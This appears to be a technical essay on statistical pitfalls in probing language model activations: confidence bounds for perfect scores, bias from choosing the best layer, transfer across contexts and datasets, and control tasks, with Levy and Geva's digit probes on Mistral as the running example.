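The researchers also fitted a probe of the same form that used binary digits instead of waves. The binary, linear and logarithmic probes each did worse than the sinusoidal probe on nearly all the models, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 20 cross-validation folds held 50 numbers.

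The probe scored zero on random and shuffled embeddings, which suggests that its correct answers depend on structure in the original embeddings and not just on the flexibility of its two tables of weights. The waves help only if the embeddings of neighbouring numbers follow a regular pattern.

The sinusoidal probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, which apparently lacks a sinusoidal pattern, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Štefánik and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the one that developed the earlier probe, later argued that number representations are always sinusoidal. They noted that the earlier probe does not enforce a strictly sinusoidal structure and might therefore fail to generalize. In the six models they tested, a sinusoidal probe never did systematically worse than the alternatives.

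For Llama 3 1B, the sinusoidal probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The test covered every number from 0 to 999, so the 99.6% accuracy needs no confidence interval as a description of how the probe did on those numbers. The four errors fell in at most four of the 20 folds, so at least 16 folds, viewed alone, would have shown 50 correct out of 50.

The study's results also suggest that at least some of the probe's errors reflect a real irregularity in the model rather than random noise. Of the four tokens the probe misread, only 4 could appear among the numbers to be added in the study's addition task, which used numbers from 1 to 499. It was in about 0.4% of the possible pairs, but 4.6% of the model's wrong answers involved a number that the probe had misread. Subtraction showed no such excess. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings of the four tokens until the probe read them correctly,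 the model's error rate on additions involving these tokens fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. They describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale.

Now suppose that the researchers had tested only 200 of the thousand numbers, chosen at random. The chance that all four failures would have been among the other 800 is

(800 × 799 × 798 × 797) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) ≈ 0.41

A test of this size would have given a perfect score 41% of the time. The corresponding lower bound of 98.5% would have been correct, since the true figure is 99.6%, but a claim that the probe can always read the number would have been false. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four failures, the test would have had to include 527 numbers, more than half of the range.

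## Picking the best layer on the same examples that score it

Levy and Geva picked Mistral's best layer by its score on the same 200 validation numbers, and the 98.5% bound doesn't account for that selection. The layer may have scored highest partly because those numbers happened to be easy for its probes.

### Thirty-two chances at a perfect score

Suppose the probes at all 32 of Mistral's layers have a true accuracy of 98%. Any one layer then reads 200 numbers out of 200 with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. If the layers make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is

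1 − (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰)³² ≈ 43%

At a true accuracy of 99%, the two figures are 13% and 99%.

Errors in real layers are correlated. All the layers are tested on the same 200 numbers, and each layer's activation is the previous layer's plus an addition, so a number that is hard to read at layer 15 is probably hard to read at layer 16 too. If every layer made identical mistakes, testing 32 layers would give no more chances at a high score than testing one. The actual errors are somewhere between identical and independent. The third column of the table treats the 32 layers as 8 independent ones, a number chosen only for illustration.

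| True accuracy of every layer | One layer perfect | At least one perfect, 8 independent layers | At least one perfect, 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 97% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 7% |
| 98% | 1.8% | 13% | 43% |
| 99% | 13% | 68% | 99% |

The winning score is also too high on average. If 32 layers are each 98% accurate and make mistakes independently, the best score averages 99.7%, but the winning layer would score about 98% on fresh numbers. The gap shrinks when layers make mistakes on the same examples, but it can't reverse, because the best score's average is always at least as high as any single layer's average.

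### A bound that allows for the choice

The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of error among the layers:

(0.05/32)^(1/200) ≈ 96.8%

A layer whose true accuracy is below 96.8% has less than a 0.05/32 chance of a perfect score. The chance that at least one such layer gets a perfect score is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is less than 5%, however the layers' mistakes overlap. Dividing 0.05 by the number of layers is a Bonferroni correction.

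For K options and n examples, the corrected bound is roughly 1 − (3 + ln K)/n, so each extra option lowers it by less than the one before. Picking the perfect score from both models' results means choosing among 64 layers, which lowers the bound to 96.5%. Counting all 15 bases as well gives 960 options and a bound of 95.2%. That count seems too harsh, since Levy and Geva set out to test base 10 and used the other bases for comparison.

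The correction also raises the possible count of hard numbers, which are numbers the probes misread whenever training leaves them out. With 32 layers to choose from, a perfect score is compatible with up to 60 hard numbers, or 3% of the range, instead of 28.

The average accuracy over layers 3 and up, 0.92 for Mistral, does not depend on choosing the best layer. It shows that the best layer's perfect score was not just luck among equally accurate layers. If every layer had a true accuracy of 92%, the chance that any of the 32 would score perfectly would be at most about two in a million. But the average can't tighten the bound on the best layer's true accuracy, because it combines about 6,000 readings of the same 200 numbers and could come from many layers close to 0.92 or from a mixture of excellent and poor ones.

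### How large the bias can get

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on simulated data. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 random features that did not differ between the classes, so no classifier could do better than guessing on new samples. They tried many settings of a classifier on each dataset, kept the setting with the lowest cross-validation error, and tested the tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

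The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another, while the true error was 50%. In roughly one dataset in five, it was below 30%, low enough to look like a real finding.

Varma and Simon explain this with a short argument. Suppose K settings have the same true error, and each estimate has an even chance of falling below it. The lowest estimate then falls below the true error with probability

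1 − (1/2)^K

The formula assumes that the estimates are independent, but estimates from settings tested on the same 40 samples aren't. The simulations don't rely on this assumption and still show a bias of 8 to 12 percentage points.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, trace the problem to the variance of the score used for selection. When they enlarged the validation set from 64 to 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones. They also found that selection can make the classifier itself worse. On the "heart" medical dataset, they compared a classifier with one width setting for all 13 features to one with a separate setting for each. The classifier with separate settings had the lower leave-one-out error after tuning (37.0 against 42.6, as a sum of squares), but it misclassified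 22.8% of the test examples, against 16.7% for the one with a single setting.

Choosing one of 32 layers is a much narrower search than tuning a setting for every feature, so it should usually bias the score less. But Cawley and Talbot's principle still applies: selection is part of fitting, and researchers should repeat it from scratch whenever they fit to a new sample.

### Keeping the choice apart from the score

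The digit experiment could keep an untouched test set by using 1,600 numbers for training, 200 for choosing the layer and 200 for the final score. A perfect test score would support a lower bound of 98.5% on accuracy without a correction, but there would be 200 fewer numbers for training. If those 400 held-out numbers were all used both to choose the layer and to score it, a perfect score for the best layer would support a bound of 98.4% after the correction. The two methods would give the same bound with exactly 20 options to choose from, and with fewer options the correction would give a higher bound than halving the held-out set.

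A separate test set keeps the final score independent of the choice of layer, but it doesn't make that choice reliable. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on language models that use tools, chose each model's layer using validation data and not the final test set. For Qwen, the validation data contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. *PRISM* cautions that its validation scores do not account for picking the best of many layers.

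*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, without using the evaluation sets. Levy and Geva could have done the same with their 1,800 training numbers. It would have taken 640 extra fits for the four base-10 digits of one model, but no extra data. Choosing the layer this way seems the best remedy for their experiment.

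Nested cross-validation runs one loop inside another. The outer loop sets aside one fold at a time for scoring. The inner loop cross-validates every layer on the remaining data, picks the best layer and refits the probe there on that same data. The researcher then scores the refitted probe on the outer fold. Every example eventually appears in a test fold, but ten outer and five inner folds would take 6,400 inner fits for the same four digits and 32 layers.

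The resulting score describes the whole procedure, including layer selection, because the selected layer can differ between outer folds. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model wrote a program, whether the program would be correct. Across 50 outer splits, the selected layer was layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times and layer 33 eight times.

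When Varma and Simon applied nested cross-validation to their signal-free data, the estimated error averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. The exact balance of the classes may explain the excess, since it can push leave-one-out scores below chance, as in the earlier example with 50 As and 50 Bs. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but this is less likely because the true error without any signal is 50% at every training size.

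Fixing the layer in advance requires no extra data or computation, but the chosen layer may be a poor one. Researchers also have to choose it before anyone sees the scores. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 83.1% at one fixed combination of settings, but acknowledges that the researchers picked this combination after examining the full sweep.

A plot of every layer's score lets readers see whether the best layer clearly beats the others, although they still have to correct for the selection themselves. Levy and Geva provide such a plot. Yen recommends one after testing the conflict probes described earlier on claims extracted from biographies. Yen measured the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the layer by held-out accuracy on the leaky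 split gave layer 20, where the AUC on one set of claims was 0.63, compared with 0.98 at layer 28.

Yen also corrected for having looked at 21 layers. In one comparison with random directions, layer 18 had a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The correction raised it to 0.93.

### Selection and refitting in The Knowing-Saying Gap

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. They trained probes to tell the corrupted problems from clean ones. For each layer, they tried the last token's activation and the average over all tokens as the probe's input. They ran five-fold cross-validation on every combination of layer and input, took the one with the highest average AUC, and refitted that probe on all the examples.

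The best AUC was above 0.98 for all five model variants and reached 0.997 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of these scores comes from the same folds used to choose the best combination, which for Llama was one of 66. Refitting on all the examples is normal practice and probably improves the probe a little, but it leaves no examples for testing the final probe, so the score reported for it comes from the five probes fitted during cross-validation.

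Goel and colleagues ran two checks. One kept all versions of a problem in the same fold, and the AUC changed by at most 0.003. That addresses leakage between near-copies. It doesn't address selection, because the layer still came from a comparison on the examples that supplied the score. (The paper is inconsistent about whether that comparison used the new folds or the original ones.)

The other check left out one of five error types at a time, such as results that were off by one or ten times too large. Probes trained on the other four types detected the omitted type with an AUC above 0.91 in every case. This is good evidence that the probes don't merely recognise surface features of particular errors. But the researchers had already chosen the layer using all five types, so the omitted type had influenced the choice. Choosing the layer again using only the four training types each time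 would have prevented this.

The bias is probably tiny here. In the check with grouped folds, the AUC varied between folds with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006. If 70 equally good combinations varied independently by that much, the best five-fold average would be too high by about 0.006 at most. That is too small to explain an AUC of 0.98 when guessing gives 0.5.

The paper's main finding is that the same probes, at the layer chosen for detecting corruption, did no better than chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Selecting the layer did not inflate this result, but the result covers only that layer, and a different one might have predicted failure better.

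### When many layers score near 100%

Goel and colleagues report the best layer for Qwen2.5-3B as 22, 26 or 27 in different parts of their paper, with AUCs of 0.994, 0.995 and 0.991. This suggests a possible reply to the worry about picking a layer on the same examples that score it, which is that the choice hardly matters if many adjacent layers score near the top.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 12 layers in each of 16 models for properties such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task. Taking the highest score across layers raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019 compared with choosing the layer on other folds. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, likewise finds that this bias may be negligible when researchers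 compare only "a few stable models".

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared ordinary and nested cross-validation, but the inner loop it describes chose the number of dimensions for the probe, not the layer. The AUC differences were only +0.005 and −0.026, and the paper concluded that selection had not inflated its scores. The test can't show this for the choice of layer.

The reply fails when scores are noisy or differ a lot between layers. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, compared choosing the layer on test data with choosing it on validation data. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, using validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer beat the model's output layer when chosen on test data but did worse than the output layer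 when chosen on validation data.

If all 32 layers had perfect scores on the 200 numbers, the reply would be right. Any layer named in advance would have had a perfect score, so the 98.5% bound would apply to it without a correction. The other 31 perfect scores still wouldn't justify a higher bound unless we knew something about how the layers' mistakes overlap. If all the layers fail on the same rare numbers, the other 31 scores add no evidence.

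Mistral's layers were not all near 100%, since they averaged 0.92 from layer 3 up, and Levy and Geva mention significant variation between layers. The layers next to its best one may also have been nearly perfect, in which case the full correction is too severe. But the fully corrected bound of 96.8% requires no assumption about those layers. It allows an error rate of up to 3.2%, about twice the rate allowed by the uncorrected bound.

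## Whether the score carries over to other contexts and datasets

Levy and Geva's perfect score on 200 numbers puts the lower bound at 98.5%, and a perfect score on 20,000 would raise it to 99.985%. Neither bound applies to a number in the middle of a sentence, because the test presented every number by itself.

Sampling error is the gap between a probe's score on a sample and its true accuracy on the population that the sample came from. More examples make it smaller. A change of distribution is a move to a different population, such as from single numbers to numbers in sentences, where the probe has another true accuracy. If the probe's accuracy is p on the old kind and p′ on the new kind, and a share q of its future examples are of the new kind, its overall accuracy will be

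(1 − q)p + qp′

A test on the old kind of example estimates only p. If 30% of future examples are numbers in sentences, a perfect score on 200 single numbers supports an overall accuracy of at least 0.7 × 98.5%, or 69%. However many single numbers the test included, this lower bound could not exceed 70%.

### How a perfect probe can fail elsewhere

Suppose a model keeps the units digit of the first number in a text along one direction and the units digit of the latest number along another. Call the two values x₁ and x₂. In a prompt with only one number, they are equal, so a linear probe

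w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

reads the digit perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Now take the sentence "The price rose from 473 to 478", where x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 8, and suppose we want the digit of the latest number. The weights (0, 1) give 8, which is right. The weights (1, 0) give 3, and the shortest weights that fit the training prompts, (½, ½), give 5.5.

All three probes would get a perfect score on held-out prompts containing one number, no matter how many prompts were tested, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in those prompts too. Testing on held-out examples can show that a probe relies on accidents of its training examples, but not that it relies on a regularity that the training and held-out examples share and that is absent elsewhere.

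The surrounding text can also make the probe misread the digit. Suppose the value along the probe's direction is t + c, where t is the digit and c depends on the text. For numbers on their own, c is constant, and the probe can subtract it. In sentences, c varies, and the probe gets the digit wrong whenever c differs from that constant by more than half a unit. Training on many different sentences helps if the digit is also encoded along a direction that the text affects less.

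### Probes trained on sums and on sentences

Štefánik and colleagues compared sinusoidal probes trained on arithmetic prompts with ones trained on ordinary text. These probes choose among the numbers from 0 to 999. The arithmetic prompts were additions of the form x₁ + x₂, and the probe had to read x₂. The researchers split the data by number, so the training, validation and test sets contained different values of x₂.

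For ordinary text, they collected almost 700,000 passages from eight datasets, covering maths problems, dates, recipes and medical diagnostic codes. Some numbers are much more common than others in such texts, so they replaced the originals with numbers drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary. They held out 100 numbers and fitted a probe at every layer of six models. Accuracy was above 70% in all but three combinations of model and layer, and above 90% in most. Nearly all the results below 80% came from the first or last layer of a model.

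Štefánik and colleagues tested probes trained on sums and probes trained on ordinary text. Both kinds did well on new numbers in the kind of context they were trained on. The probes trained on ordinary text did about as well on sums, but the probes trained on sums did not carry over to ordinary text. The researchers suggest that varied contexts act as regularization by keeping the probe from relying on features of one kind of prompt. They also warn against drawing broad conclusions about models from synthetic prompts alone.

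The comparison may be somewhat uneven, because about 84% of the passages in the eight datasets come from the arithmetic domain. If the training examples had similar proportions, the training data for the "ordinary text" probes included many numbers in mathematical settings, whereas the training data for the arithmetic probes included no recipes. The replaced numbers also make the passages less ordinary, because they can be implausible in context, such as 743 eggs in a recipe.

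Štefánik and colleagues also tested transfer between layers. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a probe trained at one layer usually worked very well at nearby layers, but the first and last layers were exceptions. They then trained probes on all layers except one and tested them on the omitted layer, using numbers that were also absent from training. Accuracy was between 95% and 100% at every intermediate layer of three models. This test is easier than it sounds because an omitted middle layer has training layers on both sides, like a block of numbers held out from the middle of a range.

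### A digit copied from the question

Štefánik and colleagues read numbers at the number's own token. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tried to read a digit at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Shalev Merin used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion. Ouro models are looped, meaning they run the same layers several times. All four models give each digit its own token.

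The standard probe in this study reduces the activation to 256 principal components and uses logistic regression to predict one of the ten digits. Random guessing scores 0.10. On bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", the probe read the units digits of both numbers from the smaller Ouro model with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy.

The probe failed on word problems when the held-out problems used templates absent from training. Its score for the last digit of the largest number in the question was 40.8%, exactly the score from always choosing the most common digit. Shalev Merin then tested other positions. The probe read a digit perfectly at the digit's own token, but from three tokens later onward its accuracy was no better than chance.

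To test whether a probe simply needs more training questions, Shalev Merin used 6,249 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In each question, the last number with at least two digits got a random units digit, so that neither common digits nor the rest of the text could reveal the answer. Every probe was tested on the same 1,000 questions and trained on a subset of the other 5,249, with each larger subset containing all the smaller ones.

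Trained on all 5,249 training questions, the best probe had an accuracy between 0.19 and 0.43, depending on the model. The standard error on 1,000 test questions is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is far too small to explain such low scores.

For the larger Qwen and Ouro models, Shalev Merin added 40,000 questions from another collection, Orca-Math, after removing any that reworded a test question. The best accuracies rose to 0.52 and 0.31. The last doubling of the training data raised accuracy by less than 0.01 on the GSM8K test questions and by 0.014 to 0.018 on held-out Orca-Math questions. By then most of the training questions came from Orca-Math, and adding more of them mainly improved accuracy on other Orca-Math questions.

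### What minimal pairs recover

The low scores could mean that the digit is absent from the last token's activation, or that it is there but hard to separate from everything else. Minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token, can distinguish these explanations because any difference between their later activations must come from that token.

Shalev Merin made ten copies of a question, one for each possible units digit of a chosen number. There were 137 such families, based on 77 questions. As a simplified model, write the activation for question q with digit t as

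h = c_q + d_t

where c_q is the question's contribution and d_t is the digit's. The average over a family is c_q + d̄, where d̄ is the average of the ten digit contributions. Subtracting it from each activation leaves

d_t − d̄

and the question's contribution is gone. The minimal-pair probe is the standard probe applied to these differences. It trains on some question templates and is scored on others, so it can succeed only if a digit changes the activation in a similar way across questions.

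This probe's accuracy on the families was 0.92 to 0.97 in the smaller Ouro model and averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in the other three models. The standard probe scored 0.12 to 0.27 on the same prompts. The next table compares the two methods on the GSM8K test questions, though the minimal-pair scores use only 100 to 150 of the 1,000 questions.

| Model | One prompt at a time, 5,249 training questions | One prompt at a time, 45,249 training questions | Minimal pairs |
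|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.36 | Not tested | 0.96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The scores for one prompt at a time come from the layer or loop that did best on the test questions. Choosing the best one raises these scores, so the true gap is probably a little wider.

The digit is therefore present at the last token, but its effect is small. In the smaller Ouro model, the spread among the ten copies of a question was only 5–7% of the spread between questions. The questions also vary strongly along the same directions as the digit, so an ordinary probe has no direction that carries the digit without much of this other variation. In bare additions the surrounding text never changes, so the same small effect is enough for a nearly perfect score.

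Swapping in a different word changes the activation more than swapping in a different digit. When Shalev Merin replaced the digit with one of ten random words, the standard probe identified the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74 in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the digit.

Changing any input token is bound to change later activations somehow, but the minimal-pair result shows that the change follows a pattern shared across questions. If the change had been different in every question, a probe trained on other questions would have failed. The pattern also carried over to numbers that the problem didn't need. In the smaller Ouro model, a probe trained on needed numbers had an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.97 on a number in an added sentence about park benches.

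A stronger objection is that the comparison gives the minimal-pair probe much more information, because it uses all ten versions of each test question. The probe can show that the digit is present, but nobody could use it to read a digit from a single new prompt. Subtracting only one other version, with a fixed digit, still gave accuracies of 0.65 to 0.90 across the four models.

These results raise a doubt about Mistral, which also gives each digit its own token. To read the thousands digit of 1,472 at the last token, a probe has to recover a digit from three tokens earlier. Levy and Geva's probes did this when the input was only a number. In Ouro, the standard probe did no better than chance at that distance in word problems, though the tokens in between were not digits of the same number.

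A model may well preserve earlier digits more clearly within a number. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where one token can hold three digits, Štefánik and colleagues could read a number's previous token from the current one with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. Whether Mistral's probes would work in sentences is still unknown, but testing this would be fairly easy.

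### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A researcher who has several datasets can test transfer without collecting new data. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher fits a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the omitted dataset, and repeats this for each dataset.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested probes that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and classify a user's message as malicious or benign. They used 29 public datasets with 168,440 examples. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the probes were more than 99% accurate. When the researchers held out whole datasets instead, five types of probe had overall accuracies between 77.5% and 82.1%.

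The results varied greatly between datasets. The table shows some of these results for the linear probe, which reads a single token, and for an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the message.

| Dataset left out | Malicious examples | Linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | None | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SafeGuard (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 30% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
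| InjecAgent (attacks through tools) | All | 100.0% | 56.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | All | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| xLAM (tool use) | None | 7.3% | 99.5% |
| APIGen-MT (tool use over several turns) | None | 0.4% | 2.8% |

For each type of probe, the standard deviation across the 29 datasets was between 0.25 and 0.30. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 under five-fold cross-validation. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.25 to 0.30 are differences in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, while the paper elsewhere gives the 0.01 in percentage points of AUC. Converting the units makes the contrast larger.

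Cross-validation gave such high scores partly because every dataset was in both the training and test folds. Of the 29 datasets, 22 contain only malicious or only benign examples. A probe could label all of these correctly by recognising which dataset a message came from, without detecting any malice. If it also chose the more common label in each of the seven mixed datasets, its total accuracy would be about 93.5%. The actual probes scored higher, so they must have learned something more, but we can't tell from cross-validation how much of their score came from recognising datasets. David and colleagues also conclude that the probes learned a mixture of intent and surface features of the datasets.

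The single-label datasets also exaggerate the variation, because all the probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5. If an unfamiliar style of text raises all of a probe's scores above the threshold, the probe gets 0% on a benign dataset and 100% on a malicious one, although it may still rank malicious messages above benign ones. AUC measures this ranking, but only on datasets with both labels. On the seven mixed datasets, the probes' average AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, compared with 0.998 for the linear probe under cross-validation. The ranking had worsened too, so moving the threshold would not fully fix the probes.

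Even success on every omitted dataset would support only a modest claim about new ones. If a probe met some standard on all 29 datasets, and these were a random sample of the datasets it might be used on, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of datasets where it meets the standard would be 0.05^(1/29), or 90%. Collections of public datasets are not random samples, so the real uncertainty is greater. The same calculation gives 47% for the four domains of ordinary text that Štefánik and colleagues used.

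### Running the same model with different rounding

The same text can produce different activations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Many programs for running language models change that order depending on the batch size (the number of inputs processed together).

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured whether this affects probes. Khatri trained 768 probes on three language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews or to detect spam, then tested each probe on activations produced with other batch sizes and number formats. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. Only 0.076% of individual answers changed.

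The effect was larger when the probes were applied to text the model was generating. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of answers changed, although accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because the new errors and new correct answers mostly cancelled out. Rounding had sometimes changed which of two nearly equally likely words the model chose, and the model then continued from a different text. 12.9% of the probes' answers changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where the generated tokens matched at the positions checked.

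When a probe has a perfect score, every changed answer is a new error, so changes cannot cancel out. If answers changed independently at a rate of 0.076%, a set of 200 would contain at least one changed answer about 14% of the time. The rate for digit probes could be quite different, since Khatri tested only two-way choices. Answers closest to the boundary are the most likely to change, which is another reason to report margins along with a perfect score.

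The model Gemma 3 4B produced activations too large for the 16-bit format float16, and Khatri excluded those runs because most of the stored values were no longer valid numbers. Apart from such failures, numerical precision seems to be a minor concern for Levy and Geva's experiment compared with a change of context.

### When a narrow test is enough

A claim limited to the kind of example tested does not need evidence of transfer. For example, a failure on numbers in sentences would not contradict the claim that certain probes can read numbers from 1 to 2,000, typed on their own, from Mistral's best layer.

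There are also good reasons to start with a narrow test. If the prompt contains only the number, a probe can't guess the digits from surrounding text. A low score on varied prompts is harder to interpret because a probe can fail even when the information is there, as the ordinary probe did with the copied digit. Some probes will also only be used on the kind of input they were tested on. If a probe will only read numbers from one fixed form, a random sample of those forms is a better test than 29 unrelated datasets.

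This defence works only if the researcher describes the kind of example precisely enough for readers to tell whether a new one belongs to it. "Numbers from 1 to 2,000 on their own" is precise enough. "Malicious messages" is too vague, because probes with near-perfect scores on 29 datasets of malicious and harmless messages did badly on some of those datasets when they were left out of training.

Readers who cite the result also have to keep to the narrow claim, which is hard because the paper's title is about how language models encode numbers in general. Levy and Geva applied their probes to only one other kind of input, number words.

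## What a perfect score says about the model itself

Even if the Mistral probes were proven to read every number correctly, both in sentences and alone, that would only establish how accurate the probes are. A claim about the model also depends on whether the information was already in the input, whether the probe computed the answer itself, and whether the model uses what the probe reads. More held-out examples don't help answer these questions, because a probe can be 100% accurate whatever the answers are.

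### Was the information already in the input?

The digits of 1,472 are in the input because someone typed them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this point in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. A network's layers can rearrange that information or lose some of it, but they can't add to it. They can also make a property easier for a simple probe to read.

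Researchers therefore compare a probe's accuracy with that of the same kind of probe trained on simpler representations. One option is layer 0, the vectors that enter the first layer. Another is static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence and so show how accurate a probe can be using the word alone. A third is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights, which shows how accurate a probe can be before the network has learned anything. If accuracy is 100% at layer 0 and stays there in later layers, the layers did not make the property readable.

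Mistral's units digit is probably such a case. Before the first layer, the last token's vector depends only on that digit. The other three digits can reach the last token only through attention. If accuracy on the tens digit rises from chance at layer 0 to 100% at a later layer, the layers must have moved that digit to the last token.

A perfect score doesn't show that the model learned to move information about the digits between tokens, because an untrained copy of Mistral would move it too. With random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens, so the first layer would add roughly an average of all the digits' contributions. A probe might tell from that average which digits the number contains, but hardly their order, since 1,472 and 1,742 would give nearly the same average. Later layers would also receive some information about order, because the activation at the second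 digit averages over only the first two digits. Training a linear probe on such a network would show whether it can read whole numbers there, and would take little compute.

Levy and Geva's comparison with other bases can't replace this test. Mistral's tokens are decimal digits, so any network that carries them forward will favour base 10, trained or not. Llama instead has a single token for each number up to 999. In an untrained Llama, the vector for 472 would be random and unrelated to the vectors for 471 and 372, so a probe could only guess the digits of a held-out number. This fits the zero that Kadlčík and colleagues got from random embeddings. Llama's 0.96 is therefore better evidence of what the model learned than Mistral's perfect score, at least for numbers up to 999.

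A probe can score nearly as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that took in ELMo's trained word vectors. The gap was larger when the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, which depends more on the rest of the sentence. On that task, the simplest probe scored 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the untrained network.

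A small gap can also come from the test set. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 probing datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. In one phrase-labeling dataset, about 90% of the test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same label. Removing those items lowered a linear probe's accuracy by a relative 12% on a trained BERT and 25% on an untrained one. Accuracy fell more on the untrained networks in 11 of the 17 datasets. Probes on these networks had scored well partly by looking up repeated items, which splitting the data by number prevents in the digit experiment.

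For the comparison with static embeddings, Pimentel and colleagues define the gain as

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the property T that remains once the activation R is known, and c(R) replaces the activation with the word's static vector. In English, the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.39 bits with static vectors and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 out of a total of 3.61 bits. BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the gain was −0.13, which is impossible in theory, because the activation determines the word and so contains everything the static vector does. The probes had simply failed to extract it from the training data available. A baseline comparison thus measures what the probes manage to extract, which can be less than what is there.

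### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by learning the labels itself. To measure how easily this happens, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. No language model could have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which label goes with which word. They then defined

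selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising arbitrary labels. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). One explanation is that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and the probe can use the word's identity as a shortcut.

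This recipe would be useless for Levy and Geva's probes if it assigned random digits to each number from 1 to 2,000. Each number appears only once, so any probe would have to guess the random digits of held-out numbers, and every accurate probe would look highly selective.

A better control would scramble the digit labels, for example by labelling every 0 as 7 and every 1 as 4, and train a circular probe on the new labels. If the model has ten separate directions for the digits, their order on the circle doesn't matter, and the probe will do about as well as before. If the digits lie on a single circle, a linear map can rotate, stretch or flip the circle but can't reorder the digits, so the probe will fail for nearly every scrambling. A high score on scrambled labels would mean that the circular order came from the probe.

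*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

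### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes with bad memories. The ideal solver for a control task is a lookup table that gives each known word its training label and guesses the most common label for the rest. But memorising words is also part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise it. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the activations:

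information ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so gives a tighter bound.

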